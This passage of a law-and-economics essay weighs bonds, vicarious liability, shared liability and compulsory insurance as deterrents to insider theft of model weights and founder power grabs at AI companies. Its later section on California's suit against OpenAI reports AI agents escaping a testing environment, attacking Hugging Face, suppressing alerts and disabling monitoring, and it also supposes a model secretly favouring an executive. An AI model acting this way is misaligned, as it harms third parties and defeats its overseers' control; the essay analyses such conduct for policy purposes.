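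Most producers could pay a $100 annual "Good Guy Fee" instead of posting a bond until the new rule ended that option in March 2002. A company with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond, and one with more than a hundred needed $250,000. About 97 per cent of bonded firms bought a guarantee rather than depositing their own assets, according to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), an earlier version of the research. A safe producer with five wells might pay about $330 a year for its bond, while a risky one might pay $2,475 and also have to provide collateral.

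Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The renewal month depended on when the firm first registered, so Boomhower could compare similar firms that came under the rule at different times. The share of firms leaving the industry rose by 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Nearly all the increase was among small firms. In the smallest fifth, 28 per cent left in the year the rule took effect, compared with about 17 per cent the year before. In the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7 per cent. Among the smallest 80 per cent of firms, production fell by about 5 per cent.

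Departing firms left behind 65 per cent fewer unplugged wells relative to the number of sites they operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25 per cent, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69 per cent. The blowout figure is less certain because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations by large drillers did not change noticeably, as one would expect if large firms could already pay for the damage they caused.

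The bonds had these effects even though, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021), they covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015. Even a small bond can improve safety if guarantors charge dangerous firms more and some of those firms leave the industry.

A large firm can also escape the cost of plugging a well by selling it to a company that will go bankrupt. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises research by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman on wells in Texas and three other states. Five years after a sale, non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had not changed hands, and the problem was worst when the buyer was small. Some sales, however, may simply put old wells in the hands of cheaper operators. If an AI company took bonds only from its own employees, risky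 work might similarly move to contractors who had posted nothing.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Before American coal companies start mining, they must show that someone will pay to restore the land. Some states let a company meet this requirement with a promise based on its own finances. GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, calls this self-bonding. Self-bonding saves the company the cost of a guarantor, but the state can seize only the company's general assets, which other creditors can also claim.

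Three large coal companies with self-bonds went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* put outstanding self-bonds at $3.86 billion, of which bankrupt companies had issued $2.4 billion. Wyoming's regulators settled for $75 million from Arch Coal against almost $500 million of clean-up costs, and for $61 million from Alpha Natural Resources against more than $400 million, according to Public News Service (2016). Demanding proper bonds at that point could have stopped the companies from operating. In May 2016, the head of the federal mining regulator advised states to accept no new self-bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016). In 2018, GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds.

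The mining industry disputed that conclusion. A spokesman told Courthouse News that GAO had not found a single self-bonded company that had failed to restore its land. That is a fair point about clean-up, since a company can reorganise in bankruptcy and continue mining, but it does not show that the promises would have paid for anything if the companies had closed. Similar promises fell short in a related scheme, where three bankrupt coal companies that had insured themselves against black lung claims left a federal fund responsible for an estimated $865 million in benefits. GAO found that they had put up only $27.4 million in collateral, about 3 per cent of that amount.

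An engineer who signs a contract to pay $20 million if he steals weights has in effect issued a self-bond. If he has only $4 million, the company is in the same position as Wyoming. A founder's pledge of shares in his own company is only slightly better, because their price may collapse when he commits the act.

### Which insider acts a bond could deter

The Texas results only partly apply to individuals. A guarantor can price a small oil company's risk because thousands of similar companies have left records of leaks and violations. No such record exists for engineers who might steal a frontier model, and an insider planning a theft will try to look like his colleagues. Much of the improvement in Texas came from dangerous firms leaving. A deposit might keep out some dishonest applicants, but it would also keep out honest researchers without savings.

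Research on individual employees mostly concerns the chance of being caught rather than the size of the penalty. *Cleaning House* examined 392 restaurants that installed software to detect staff theft, and found that theft fell and productivity rose. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely a company checked its call-centre workers. Many workers cheated more when checks became less frequent, but a substantial share did not, and the difference was related to how well they thought their employer treated them. This gives some support to the worry about morale, since a bond that people resent might increase the misconduct it is meant to prevent. Neither study involved a bond or anything close to a catastrophic act.

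Bonds look most promising for breaches of access rules that bring the insider a modest gain. Suppose an engineer could add $100,000 to his signing bonus at a new employer by taking confidential files with him, and his current employer would catch him 80 per cent of the time. A $125,000 bond would deter him even if he kept the bonus. Many AI engineers could post that amount, or their employer could set it aside from a year's pay. The bond would also discourage people from copying files home for convenience. With fewer harmless breaches in the logs, security staff would have a better chance of noticing a serious one.

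A theft worth $10 million is harder to deter. At the same chance of enforcement, it requires a bond of $2.5 million if the thief would lose the proceeds and $12.5 million if he would keep them. An engineer with $4 million might be able to post the smaller bond, though few would agree to lock up more than half of what they own. A senior researcher with $30 million could post either.

A founder who made a bid for control would lose the bond only if the attempt failed. If control is worth $10 billion to him and the attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a bond of about $101 million would be enough, and a rich founder could post it. At a 20 per cent chance, the bond would have to be $2.5 billion, which is all that creditors could take from a founder with $5 billion of shares. If control is worth $100 billion to him, the bond at the same 20 per cent chance would have to be $25 billion. The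 company would also have to demand the deposit before he became dangerous, and its board may be unwilling to demand it.

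## Making the company pay

Most insiders could not pay for a catastrophe or post a bond large enough to deter one, but their employer usually has far more money. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It gives victims a richer defendant and the employer a reason to screen its staff, limit their access and check what they do.

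Vicarious liability adds no incentive when the company is the only victim. If an engineer sells stolen weights to a competitor, his employer already bears the loss and so has a reason to prevent the theft. It matters when a buyer uses the model to hurt people outside the company.

### Deliberate wrongs and the scope of employment

An employer can often avoid paying for an employee's deliberate wrong by arguing that it was not part of the job. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, another summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an employee acts outside the scope of employment when he pursues his own course of conduct and does not intend it to serve the employer in any way. California's courts use a broader test. They can hold an employer liable for an act that did not benefit the employer if the job created the risk and the act was a foreseeable outgrowth of the job.

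*Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991) is an extreme example. A uniformed police sergeant on duty stopped a woman for erratic driving, drove her home and raped her. The California Supreme Court held the city liable because the city had given him the authority over her that he abused. Later decisions have mostly confined this reasoning to the police.

The UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), whose facts are much closer to what an AI company might face. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning. When the company gave him its payroll data to pass to its outside auditors, he kept a copy and posted the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. More than 9,000 of them sued Morrisons. The court held that the company was not vicariously liable because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta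 and not his employer's business, even though his job had given him the data.

An engineer who sells weights to a criminal gang for his own profit closely resembles Skelton, so the gang's victims might well lose a vicarious liability claim against his employer. If an engineer instead hacked a hospital for patient records to train his employer's next model, the victims would have a better chance against the employer, because he meant to benefit it.

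Victims who lose on this point can still argue that the company was itself negligent, for example because it gave a man with a known grudge unrestricted access. Employers are also generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors, which gives an AI company one more reason to contract out risky work.

### Supervision and silence

Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, explained why an employer's liability matters most when its employees cannot pay. Suppose an engineer's job carries a 1 per cent chance each year of accidentally causing strangers $100 million of harm. If he alone were liable and could pay in full, he would want about $1 million a year in extra salary. The company would therefore bear the cost of the risk, and would pay for any supervision that cost less than it saved. But an engineer with $4 million would ask for only about $40,000, because he cannot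 lose more than he has. Vicarious liability makes the company bear the other $960,000 as well.

The company also has to be able to see what the engineer is doing. Sykes found that if it cannot, moving liability from him to the company may make him less careful, since he no longer expects to lose his savings. In practice the employee remains legally liable too, but claimants who can sue a rich company have little reason to pursue him.

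A more serious problem is that strict vicarious liability can discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing or reporting it, because what it finds may help victims win lawsuits against it (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997, *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*).

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an insider causes strangers $100 million of harm, and the victims can trace it to the company only one time in five. The company's expected liability is $2 million. If it reviews its logs and reports what it finds, the chance of harm falls to 6 per cent, but the victims can now trace the harm to the company four times in five. Expected liability rises to $4.8 million. The reviews prevent $4 million of expected harm but leave the company $2.8 million worse off, not counting the cost of the reviews themselves.

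Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on how the company behaved. In this example, a court could multiply damages by five if the company failed to check or hid what it found. Its expected liability would rise to $10 million, the whole expected harm, while a company that checked and reported would still face $4.8 million. The remedy works only if the company can pay $500 million instead of $100 million.

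### What developers could pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups plausibly could not, because they had little besides software and the knowledge of staff who were free to leave. OpenAI was a hard case because its investors might provide the money or might rush to sell.

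Those judgements rested on finances from mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion and its value at about $60 billion. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public showed $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Anthropic could pay $20 billion with about 15 per cent of those funds. It also reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to an accounting charge that used no cash.

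Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash would cover only 13 per cent of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe, and victims would probably have to share it with other creditors. A New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express put the company's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some are conditional. If Anthropic collapsed and its suppliers proved claims for half of that, each creditor would get about nine cents in the dollar from the cash.

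A company's creditors can also take over the business itself and so collect its future profits, while an engineer's creditors can hardly reach future earnings. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after its equipment started deadly wildfires. Its settlement with the victims was nominally worth $13.5 billion, about half of it in shares of the reorganised company.

How much an AI company would be worth when victims sought damages is very uncertain. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion around the time of its IPO filing, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. That fall happened without any catastrophe. If an insider's act cut the $1.5 trillion by 90 per cent, the company would be worth $150 billion, little more than the cash it held in June.

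Trout thinks the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more than limited wealth does. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He may be right about the race, but the thought experiment does not show that liability is a weak deterrent. A company worth hundreds of billions already has more than $80 billion to lose, so having to hold some of it in cash changes little. A threat to collect the full $1 trillion, if anyone could carry it out, might change its behavior a good deal.

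### Lenders who get paid first

A company can also reduce what victims can collect by borrowing against its assets, because the secured lender can normally take those assets in bankruptcy before the victims get anything. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) analyzes how such borrowing affects the care a company takes to prevent harm.

Suppose a company has $100 billion in assets and $60 billion in debt, and faces a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost more than everything it owns. If the debt is secured, the lenders get their $60 billion whatever happens, so, ignoring ordinary interest, they ask for only that much in repayment. In a catastrophe, the owners would lose the remaining $40 billion, which would go to the victims.

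If victims were paid before the lenders, they would receive the whole $100 billion and the lenders nothing. To make up for that risk, the lenders would demand about $66.7 billion if there was no catastrophe. The owners would have only $33.3 billion to lose and would take less care. For a fixed amount of borrowing, secured debt is therefore better for safety but worse for compensation.

However, the owners choose how much to borrow. If they raise the secured debt to $90 billion and pay themselves the extra $30 billion, they have only $10 billion left to lose, and victims could collect no more than that. Che and Spier would let secured lenders rank ahead of victims up to a fixed limit and rank any further borrowing behind the victims' claims.

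Leasing has a similar effect, because victims cannot take chips that belong to someone else. In 2026 SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. Trout could not tell in 2025 whether xAI owned the 200,000 chips in its Colossus supercomputer, worth roughly $4 billion, or rented them. Companies have ordinary financial reasons to lease, but leasing still leaves victims with less to collect.

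A rich company can also put dangerous work in a subsidiary, because a parent is generally not liable for a subsidiary's debts. If Alphabet did this, victims could reach its hundreds of billions only by holding Alphabet itself liable. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that firms' efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980.

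### When the wrongdoer runs the company

Vicarious liability relies on someone at the company being able to supervise the wrongdoer. But a chief executive who misuses the models supervises the people who would have to stop him. If the company has to pay, its shareholders share the loss in proportion to their holdings. A founder with 1 per cent of the shares bears $200 million of a $20 billion judgment, so an act that brought him $1 billion would still be profitable for him unless someone could also collect from him personally.

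Some companies separate control from ownership even further. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and no right to any of the company's profits or assets. Its holder can therefore outvote everyone else without having to bear a matching part of what the company pays in damages. (The founders would still lose money on any ordinary shares they own.)

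That share will go to a company whose initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, so no one founder would control it alone. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. A chief executive who wanted to stop Anthropic from suing him would therefore need either a passive board or the support of enough co-founders and employees.

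A leader who does control the board can have the company drop its claim against him, or settle it for very little. He could lose this power if the company went bankrupt. Managers normally stay in charge of an American company while it reorganises, but in cases of fraud the judge can replace them with a trustee, who can sue on the company's behalf. That would help creditors recover some money, unless the leader had already moved the models, or himself, beyond the court's reach.

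### Charging for smaller incidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes harm its developer can pay for, and the case shows that the developer also risked a catastrophe too large to pay for. The developer would then pay the expected cost of the catastrophe through these smaller cases, before any catastrophe happened.

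Suppose a risk could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and smaller incidents that reveal the risk are 100 times as frequent. The company should then pay $1 trillion divided by 100, or $10 billion, for each incident, on top of ordinary damages. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, it costs society an average of $1 billion a year. Incidents would happen about once every ten years, so the extra payments would also average $1 billion a year. If the company could pay $130 billion after the catastrophe, $870 billion would go uncollected, and the extra payment per incident would fall to $8.7 billion.

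The result depends heavily on a ratio that nobody has measured.

| Incidents per catastrophe | Extra damages for each incident | Share of Anthropic's June 2026 cash and short-term investments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion | 76 per cent |
| 100 | $10 billion | 8 per cent |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 0.8 per cent |

Two experts might easily disagree about the ratio by a factor of ten, and a jury would have to choose between them. The approach also works only if the company prevents incidents in ways that make catastrophes less likely. If it uses a patch that stops the incidents but leaves the underlying danger in place, it avoids the damages and society remains at risk.

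American law would have to change, too. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice, fraud or reckless conduct, and Weil wants them to be available without any of these. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the ordinary damages. Punitive damages of $10 billion for an incident that caused $50 million of harm would be 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a far greater loss. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the case, and the future victims of a catastrophe are all outside the case.

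Weil's method suits accidents better than deliberate insider acts. The clearest warning of a catastrophic theft is a failed attempt at one. But if security staff catch an engineer copying weights, usually nobody outside the company has been harmed, so nobody can bring a claim in which a court could add the $10 billion. If someone could, the company would have a very strong reason to hide the attempt, as Arlen and Kraakman's analysis predicts.

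Making a company pay for the larger risk that a small harm reveals might work better for secret loyalties. Suppose researchers discovered that a company's customer-service model quietly favoured one executive's interests. Customers might have lost only a little money, but a court could treat the loyalty as a warning about the company's models used in ministries and armies. The prospect of $10 billion in damages would give the board a strong reason to have outsiders inspect the company's training methods.

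The executive would respond differently from the board. He pays only through his shares, and if he expects to control the state within a year, an average cost to the company of $1 billion a year would matter little to him. He also has reason to avoid small incidents, because they might expose him.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that other developers pay the damages the responsible one cannot. He borrows the idea from American state funds through which insurers cover claims against a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it posed, which a regulator could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. A company could therefore cut its share by becoming safer.

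Suppose a developer causes $150 billion of harm and can pay $130 billion. A rival with a 30 per cent share would owe $6 billion of the remaining $20 billion, which a large AI company could pay. If the harm were $1 trillion, the same rival would owe $261 billion, roughly twice what Anthropic held in June 2026. Friedman's scheme lets victims collect up to the wealth of the whole industry instead of one company, but the harm from an extreme catastrophe could still exceed that limit, and trying to collect might bankrupt companies that had behaved well.

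Friedman hopes rivals will watch each other. If the $1 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it costs the rival $261 million a year on average, assuming the rival could pay. The rival would therefore gain from spending up to that amount to remove the danger. Companies might share safety tools, agree on outside audits or set up a joint insurance fund that charges careless members more. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law so that they could do this without legal risk.

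The obvious objection is moral hazard, meaning that a company takes less care when someone else bears the cost. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has spent everything it has, so that it loses as much as it would without the scheme. He would consider exceptions if the company's failure might itself be dangerous, for instance because a foreign competitor could buy its technology, and he suggests making the company repay its rivals over time.

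Rivals are badly placed to watch each other's insiders. They would need access logs and personnel records to find an engineer who is planning a theft, and no AI company would want to show those to a competitor. Some thefts also benefit a rival. If xAI is right about Xuechen Li, he copied its files while preparing to join OpenAI, the sort of company that would have to keep watch under the scheme.

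Rivals could more easily check how power is divided at the top of a company. They could ask for an auditor's certificate that no executive acting alone can switch off the logs, and refuse to insure a company without one. They would have the money, expertise and commercial motive to complain if a chief executive gathered too much control, while employees and shareholders may lack at least one of these.

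Friedman notes that his scheme depends on the underlying law, because rivals pay nothing unless a court first holds the responsible company liable. This is a serious weakness when an insider acts for himself. If a court decided, as in the Morrisons case, that he was pursuing a private purpose, the company might not be liable, and its rivals would then owe nothing either. If he had taken control of the courts, there would be no judgment for the rivals to help pay.

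### Illinois, the ARCH Act and the Hugging Face attack

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would reduce developers' liability. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would no longer be liable for "critical harms" it caused through carelessness, only for those it caused intentionally or recklessly. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model.

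The bill defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Many insider acts would fall outside this definition. If an engineer directed a model to empty thousands of bank accounts, a human would have intervened, so the shield would not apply and ordinary law would govern his employer's liability. If he instead sold the weights to people who built a biological weapon, his employer could use the shield unless it had been reckless. The protocol would have to cover how the company protects unreleased weights from its own staff, but the bill sets no minimum standard for this. A chief executive's deliberate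 act would probably count as the company's, so the company would lose the shield.

OpenAI supported the bill, saying it wanted states to have consistent safety rules that could inform a national framework. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The bill missed its deadlines, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

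Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which both companies supported and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, it takes effect in 2028, lets the state attorney general seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, and creates no new right for private citizens to sue. Victims are left with whatever claims they already had. The audits could still reveal weak controls on insiders, which companies have some reason to hide when they face ordinary damages.

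The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants much stricter liability. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill that has no force until a state legislature adopts it. It would treat developing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would be strictly liable if a model killed 100 people, seriously hurt 500, caused more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

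Strict liability of this kind would let victims avoid the scope-of-employment test. They would need to show that the model caused the harm, and the company could not escape liability by proving that a rogue engineer had used the model for his own purposes. The bill has no exception for stolen models, although a company might still argue that a thief's later crimes were too remote from anything the company did.

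The ARCH Act would do less to ensure that developers can pay. If several developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, which helps when at least one is rich. But the bill would not require developers to hold insurance, post a bond or prove that they could pay. It would also treat anyone with day-to-day managerial control over a developer's AI work as a developer, so a chief executive could be personally liable.

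On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The suit is the year's main test of a company's responsibility for its AI systems. AI agents, not an employee, carried out the attack after escaping a testing environment. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face's systems "on its own". About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

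Vicarious liability traditionally requires a human employee or agent, and an AI system is not a legal person. Bonta's case avoids this problem because it is about OpenAI's own conduct. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, which he says violated California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. A victim of a human insider could similarly argue that the company's controls were weak, without having to show that the insider was acting for the company.

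The suit also alleges that OpenAI's internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An insider could use such agents to hide his activity, so better controls on the agents could also make it harder for him to avoid detection.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company says it has investigated the incident openly and strengthened its safeguards. In August, it asked California to toughen SB 53, an AI safety law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). As of 17 November, no court had ruled on Bonta's claims.

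Arlen and Kraakman's concern about reporting applies here. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites more than 80 cases in which agents escaped OpenAI's control during tests, a count that OpenAI itself gave to Bonta's office. Bonta then called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, so the company may have had little choice about what it disclosed. Another developer that has not yet been subpoenaed might decide to count its incidents less carefully.

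The state wants a court to order better safeguards and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. The penalty could be much larger if the court counted every person OpenAI misled, but it would take four million violations to reach the $10 billion in the example of Weil's method. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court-ordered safeguards would probably matter more than the penalties.

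## Compulsory insurance

A law could require AI companies to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer's money would be available to pay damages as well as their own. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect a company's defences against its own staff, since it would have to pay if those defences failed. Whether such a law makes anyone more careful depends mostly on what the insurer can see.

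### Why people who cannot pay do not insure

Insurance is poor value for someone who could leave most of the loss with his victims. Without it, the engineer with $100 million who could cause a $10 billion leak expects to bear $3.3 million, including the cost of his care. If he bought full cover at a fair premium that depended on how careful he was, he would take $6.9 million worth of care and pay a premium of $1 million. The extra care would cut the chance of a leak from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but he would expect to bear $4.6 million more than if he stayed uninsured.

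Fear of ruin leads people to buy liability insurance only if they are already rich. Shavell proved in 1986 that, for a fixed risk, a risk-averse person buys no insurance below some level of wealth and full cover above it. If well-being is proportional to the square root of wealth, and there is a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, the threshold is about $5 billion, or half the loss.

Shavell also found that nobody buys insurance when courts apply a negligence rule without error, because careful people have no liability to insure and the rest are too poor for insurance to be worthwhile. Careful people might buy it if they thought a court could wrongly find them negligent.

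### When compulsory cover improves care

Under Shavell's Proposition 3, a law that makes everyone buy full insurance leads everyone to take the best level of care if insurers can observe care, because they charge careless people more. If insurers cannot observe care, the premium is the same however someone behaves, and a fully insured person has no financial reason to take any care.

His example is an electricity company with $200 million that must carry $1 billion of insurance for a nuclear plant. The table adds figures to this example, on the assumption that care reduces the company's risk at the same rate as it reduced the engineer's.

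| Insurance | Care taken | Chance of an accident | Fair premium | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 million | 1 in 200 | None | $5 million |
| Full cover, insurer can observe care | $4.6 million | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Full cover, insurer cannot observe care | None | 1 in 10 | $100 million | $100 million |

Compulsory insurance cuts expected harm by 80% if the insurer can check what the company does, but makes it 20 times as large if the insurer cannot.

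Proposition 4 concerns the opposite policy, a ban on liability insurance. A ban makes sense only where insurers cannot observe how much care people take, because it then keeps cautious people's own wealth at risk. The Soviet Union had such a ban, apparently because officials feared insurance would weaken deterrence.

Insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an inspector can verify at low cost, with how well a plant trains its operators. An AI lab's insurer could test whether one engineer can export a model's weights without a colleague's approval. It would have much more trouble telling whether security staff read alerts properly or whether a researcher with a grudge is planning to cause harm.

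### Insurance or a minimum level of wealth

A government could restrict a dangerous activity to people with enough money, instead of requiring insurance. Shavell (2005) compared the two policies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

One of his examples is an activity with a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 of harm, whatever care people take. A third of people gain $15 from it and the rest gain $5. Because the expected harm is $10, only people who gain $15 should take part. Requiring participants to have at least $50 in assets deters everyone who gains $5, since they would expect to lose at least $5 in damages. But it also excludes people who would gain $15 but own less than $50. Compulsory insurance lets in anyone who can afford the $10 premium, and still deters those who gain only $5.

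Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care. If they cannot, either might be better. An asset requirement leaves people who meet it with all their wealth at stake, whereas insurance can make policyholders less careful.

Insurance can lead people to take less care even when an accident would still bankrupt them, because the premium leaves them with less to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose. This effect is small when accidents are rare. Suppose the electricity company could count its own $200 million towards the $1 billion and had to insure only the rest. Even if the insurer could not observe how much care the company took, the premium would be about $4 million. The company would still have $196 million to lose, so it would take almost as much care as without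 insurance.

Insurance that pays only after the company's own money runs out gets victims more compensation and leaves the company with nearly as much reason to be careful as it had without insurance. If the insurer pays first, the company has less reason to be careful, because the insurance covers losses that the company could have paid itself.

An asset requirement would be a poor way to choose who works with model weights. A $1 billion minimum would exclude nearly every engineer but admit a few founders, who are the insiders most likely to be able to seize power. An asset requirement makes more sense for companies. Shavell points out that a company can borrow against its future profits to pay an insurance premium, so compulsory insurance is less likely to prevent worthwhile business activity than worthwhile driving.

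### Insurers do not pay for the insured's own deliberate wrongs

An insider who plans a theft cannot buy liability insurance for it. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss that the insured wilfully caused, but carelessness remains insurable. Courts read this rule into every policy, whatever its wording. In most other American states, policy exclusions and public policy have a similar effect.

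The law bars insurance for deliberate wrongdoing because of moral hazard. An engineer with full cover for stealing model weights could keep the gain while his insurer paid the victims. The bar preserves what little deterrence his own wealth provides, but it also means that requiring engineers to carry insurance would do nothing about deliberate theft, though it could help with accidental leaks.

An innocent employer can still get cover for harm its employee caused on purpose. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a schoolgirl alleged that a building company's employee had abused her while he worked at her school. The California Supreme Court held that the company's carelessness in hiring and supervising him could count as an accident under its liability policy. Section 533 also does not stop an insurer from paying when an employer is liable only because the law holds it responsible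 for its employee's acts.

Compulsory insurance covers an AI company against a rogue engineer, but perhaps not against its own chief executive. If the chief executive controls the company and orders a catastrophic act, a court may treat the act as the company's own, and the insurer could refuse to pay. The victims would then lose the insurance when they might need it most.

A legislature could change this. Britain makes drivers insure against injuring other people, and an industry body, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, compensates victims of uninsured drivers. In *Gardner v. Moore* (1984), an uninsured driver had deliberately run a man down. The House of Lords held that the bureau had to pay the victim, though it could try to recover the money from the driver. An AI insurance law could make insurers pay the victims of any insider, including a chief executive, and then let them sue the insider.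 The insider would still risk losing everything he owns, and the insurer would bear whatever he couldn't pay.

Some penalties are uninsurable even if nobody acted on purpose. Section 533.5 bars insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution when California's attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI itself would therefore have to pay any such penalties in the Hugging Face case.

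### Crime policies, liability policies and the company's controls

Companies usually insure against dishonest staff with a crime policy, which works like a fidelity bond. It pays the company for its own loss, whereas a liability policy pays others the company has harmed. If an engineer sells stolen weights to a gang that then attacks a hospital, the loss of the weights falls under the crime policy and the hospital's claim falls under the liability policy.

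The crime policy would probably pay little or nothing for the weights. Standard American forms cover money, securities and other tangible property, and exclude computer programs and electronic data. A company could negotiate broader cover, but an insurer would struggle to agree on the value of a secret that the company still has after the theft.

Liability cover is more important for the public, because it gives the insurer a reason to prevent harm to strangers. Suppose an insider has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm for which his employer is liable, and better controls would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. An insurer that recognises the improvement can reduce the fair premium from $20 million to $4 million, so the employer gains from any controls that cost less than $16 million a year. If the premium does not depend on the controls and the employer pays only the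 first $200 million of any loss, the controls save it only $1.6 million a year on average.

Compulsory insurance can change an insider's chance of success and his chance of getting caught, but not what he gains from the act or what he owns. If an insurer insists on log copies that no employee can alter, and this raises the chance of enforcement from 40 to 80 per cent, the most that an engineer with $4 million can expect to lose rises from $1.6 million to $3.2 million. An insurer that has paid a large claim might also pursue him more persistently than scattered victims would. But he still cannot lose more than $4 million, so most of the benefit would have to come from controls that stop the theft.

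### How much cover insurers sell

Trout based his $20 billion limit for commercial insurance on the largest cover he could find. The biggest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, were in the low billions, and a few companies held several such policies. American property and liability insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses. A $1 trillion AI catastrophe would use up nearly all of that surplus, which also backs the insurance on the country's homes, cars and factories.

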